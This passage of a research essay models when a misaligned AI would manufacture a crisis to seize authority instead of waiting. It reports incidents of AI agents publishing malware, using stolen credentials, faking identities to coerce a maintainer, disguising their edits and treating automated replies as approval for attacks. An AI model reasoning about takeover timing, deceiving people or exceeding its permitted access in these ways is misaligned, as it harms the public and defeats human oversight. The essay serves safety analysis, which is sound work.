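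An AI also has more reason to wait if the wait is shorter. With a 10% monthly risk, it has a 53% chance of lasting six months and a 28% chance of lasting twelve. If progress cut the wait from twelve months to six without changing the monthly risk, the AI would switch from preferring a crisis to preferring to wait.

But faster progress would probably also raise the monthly risk, because developers would replace their models more often. If the wait halved and replacements came twice as often, the AI would face the same number of replacements, and s would stay at 28%. The value of s depends on how many replacements the AI's goals must survive and how likely they are to survive each one.

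Even as the leading systems advance, an individual model may never move past the middle level by itself, because developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged after releasing it. It could gain better tools or more computing power, but otherwise it would have to rely on a successor with similar goals. If it doesn't expect one, progress elsewhere only makes its position worse. Companies behind the leaders will also keep producing middle-level models after the leaders have advanced beyond that level, though the world may be better defended by then.

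### Better defences

In a comment on Leong's post, Barnett argues that the ability needed to take over the world increases as technology improves. Having a gun doesn't make someone powerful if everyone else has one too. Similarly, an AI that could have overpowered the world of 2026 might have little chance against a later world full of equally capable systems.

Defences can widen or narrow the range of s in which manufacturing a crisis is the better choice, depending on what they protect. Suppose better military security reduces the AI's eventual chance of direct seizure from 90% to 50%. Waiting is then worth less, so manufacturing a crisis is better whenever s is below about 0.54, up from 0.30. If defences against pandemics and cyberattacks instead halve the AI's chance of causing a crisis, from 80% to 40%, the threshold falls to about 0.17. With both improvements, it is almost unchanged,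 at about 0.31.

A government that protected only its weapons could therefore make a manufactured crisis more attractive to a misaligned AI, even while reducing the total risk of takeover. Better attribution, by contrast, works against every kind of crisis.

### Other options and other AIs

The model favours manufacturing a crisis by assuming that an AI whose crisis fails without being traced can go back to waiting with its prospects unchanged. In RAND's exercises, however, players wanted to isolate data centres whoever was responsible for the attack. If an untraced failure halved the AI's chance of surviving until it could seize power, manufacturing a crisis would beat waiting only if s was below about 0.18.

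It also leaves out deals. An AI that expects to be replaced and would probably fail to take over has good reason to accept an offer, such as a promise to respect some of its wishes if it admits that it is misaligned. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that earlier work saw people's inability to make credible promises as a major obstacle, but argues that this is easier to solve than others expect. At the middle level, an AI that could count on a deal worth more than about 0.27 would do better taking it than manufacturing a crisis. Deals would help most with the AIs that have the least time, since they have the strongest reason to gamble.

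The model also leaves out the choices of other AIs. Several systems might reach the middle level together, each with a reason to act before the others. An AI that would gain from revealing a competitor's plan might also watch for signs of such plans, which would lower u for all of them. If two AIs started crises at about the same time, neither could predict the response well, because people would be reacting to both.

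Finally, the model assumes that an AI that waits does nothing until it can seize power directly. A real AI could use the time to gain authority through ordinary work. If that gave it more than about a 27% chance of lasting control, it would have no reason to manufacture a crisis at the middle level of capability. But gaining authority this way might take years, and an AI with only a few months left couldn't count on it.

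## Would an AI avoid the strategy because it is a bad one?

People start businesses and wars when they should expect to fail, and an AI might start a crisis in the same way. An AI will reliably avoid a dominated strategy only if it compares the strategy with the alternatives, estimates their payoffs well and acts on the result. An AI that fails at any of these steps could gamble early by mistake, though one that is about to be replaced may have a good reason to.

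### Does the AI compare its options?

Carlsmith points out that a language model might be able to plan even though planning doesn't drive its behaviour. If someone asked such a model to compare five routes to power, it could write a sensible answer and then act without making any such comparison. He adds that an AI that does plan may never consider going rogue, even if it would have liked the idea. This can protect people, because an AI that never thinks of causing a crisis won't deliberately cause one. But an AI could also think of causing a crisis and overlook the option of waiting.

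An agent may also choose one step at a time and never evaluate the whole plan. In its assessment of four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, Anthropic describes a security exercise in which its model Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of data. A configuration error had left the model connected to the real internet. It decided to publish malicious software, but it needed an account to do that and an email address to open the account. At one point it was looking for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

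Each step made sense as a way to complete the one before, but the whole sequence was far out of proportion to the goal of passing an exercise. An AI could also cause a crisis step by step in this way. The AI in the payments example might cause a small fault to show how useful it is, then a larger one to distract engineers from the first.

### How well do models judge their own chances?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own success, and whether their predictions improve as they work through a multi-step task. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would pass from the ones they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models. On the multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident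 as they progressed. After failing, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions, while others didn't.

In these experiments, the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they chose badly because those estimates were too high.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that had finished their work and only had to judge whether they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model put its chance of success at 77% when its actual success rate was 22%. Prompting agents to challenge their own answers reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

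Both studies used models that are now outdated, and newer ones may judge their own abilities more accurately. But a plan to manufacture a crisis is harder to judge than the tasks in these studies, because an AI would have little experience of steering governments.

Overconfidence could lead an AI to manufacture a crisis when waiting would serve it better, as the invented numbers for an AI at the middle level of capability illustrate. With accurate estimates, that AI prefers a crisis to waiting only if its chance of surviving with its goals intact is below about 30%. Now suppose it believes that the response has an 80% chance of favouring it, when the true figure is 40%, and that it has a 90% chance of avoiding detection, when the true figure is 70%. It then prefers a crisis whenever its chance of surviving is below about 82%. If that chance is 60%, the AI values the crisis at 0.62, but the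 crisis is really worth 0.43 to it and waiting is worth 0.54.

An overconfident AI would overrate its other options too, though not equally. It could overrate a plan with an 80% chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, but one with an 11% chance by up to 89. It would therefore tend to favour long shots, though not necessarily a manufactured crisis. If it overrated its hacking more than its understanding of politics, it would be more likely to attempt direct seizure too soon.

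### Would a system close to takeover make such mistakes?

In an online discussion of whether an AI can safely wait, one participant thought that by the time a system had more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, it would think and behave quite rationally, and so wouldn't make serious mistakes of this kind. He agreed that weaker systems would probably do reckless things before then, but didn't think they would pose a risk of takeover.

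Another participant expected more variety in when AIs would act. The first systems capable of taking over might not face much pressure to time their attempts rationally, so some would try to break out early whether or not it made sense, and others would wait too long. He accepted that such systems would understand the world well, but deciding how much to sacrifice now for a future version of oneself is a different skill, and training might never have selected for it.

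A third participant argued that the usual pessimistic assumptions about AI make premature attacks extremely likely, mainly because of overconfidence. If developers produce many misaligned systems of varying ability, the first attempt is likely to come from one that overestimates itself rather than the one most likely to succeed.

The first two views conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns takeover and the other attempts. An AI at the low level in the earlier model falls far below the 5% mark but could still cause a crisis. People would therefore still be at risk even if every system capable of taking over were perfectly rational.

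The chance that at least one misaligned system wrongly decides to cause a crisis also grows with the number of systems able to cause one. If there were 50 such systems, and each independently had a 2% chance of making this mistake, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one did. This is related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so the relevant number is closer to the number of different models than to the number of copies.

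### Drastic actions for small rewards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen agents take drastic action for very little gain. In July 2026 it tested seven models on simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. The models had live internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

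In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. When people challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The agent stood to gain only the solution to a test. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, which partly explains why it looked elsewhere. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. This is the closest real example of an AI ignoring a simpler route in favour of a more harmful one, although the agent might have failed at the simpler route too.

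AISI then simulated the problem in an environment in which no one could be harmed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models sometimes attacked outside software suppliers when given difficult security challenges. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

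Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

The two tests show that capable models will sometimes attempt serious harm for a trivial reward. The tests are poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI had asked the models to hack and had removed filters that the public versions have. In the first test, as OpenAI notes, nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. In the second, AISI thinks Astra may have behaved worse partly because it recognised it was in a simulation.

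In OpenAI's tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, the reverse of AISI's ranking. A model's recklessness seems to depend heavily on the task, and nobody has measured recklessness in an AI that is trying to gain authority over a government.

### When the reasoning follows the action

AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. The model would agree that an attack would be harmful,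 then carry one out. It often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the same incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Capable models therefore differ in how often they do this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) extends the work to 100 varied simulated scenarios, and AISI found unsanctioned attacks by other models, including GPT-6 Astra.

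Anthropic found a clearer sign that the model's reasoning was biased in the incident with the malicious software. It showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that weren't working on the task, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could apparently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no attack to justify. During the incident, it did stop when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet.

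A model that admits an action is harmful and then takes it may simply care more about finishing the task than avoiding the harm, so these results don't prove that a misaligned AI would knowingly choose an option that was worse for itself. The bias is still a problem for the redundancy argument, because it could lead an AI that had already begun preparing a crisis to dismiss signs that investigators were close or that a government would respond badly. The AI would still appear to be comparing its options, but the comparison would favour whatever it was already doing.

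### Has an AI ever caused a crisis to gain authority?

As of early December 2026, no documented case shows an AI causing a crisis to gain authority. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly looking for information about how a test was scored. The agents in AISI's test were trying to solve the challenge, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents.

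In one case outside a test, an AI agent used coercion. After a volunteer rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software library, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic treats this as a real-world warning sign. But the agent was trying to get one piece of code accepted, and it neither caused an emergency nor offered to solve one.

In late 2026 a larger AI-assisted cyberattack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of benefit recipients still couldn't use many of its online services. The government had not yet said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, a Turkish news report. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions the outage among recent attacks that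 have made people wonder about rogue AI, but gives no evidence that one was involved. People can use AI to carry out attacks for their own reasons, and there is no sign that any AI gained authority from this one.

### Attempts that fail

In the earlier model, most of the crises that middle-level AIs cause gain them nothing. About 11 of every 80 lead to lasting control. If investigators were equally likely to trace any of the crises, they would trace about 24 of the other 69 to the AI. The remaining 45 or so would do their damage without anyone knowing that an AI was responsible.

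People sometimes hope that a failed attempt would warn them before a more capable AI made a better one. The crises that investigators traced could provide such a warning. After its July incident, AISI began building tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team looking for dangerous capabilities, told his staff to remember the Hugging Face intrusion as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

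People don't always act on warnings quickly enough. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in that intrusion, and AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes cheated in its hacking evaluations. Four days later, agents in AISI's own test began targeting strangers on the internet. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. No serious harm followed, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

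If a reckless AI tried to manufacture a crisis and failed publicly, people might tighten their controls on every system, and a more patient misaligned AI could lose years of preparation. The patient AI would therefore have a reason to expose the reckless one before it acted, or to carry out its own plan sooner.
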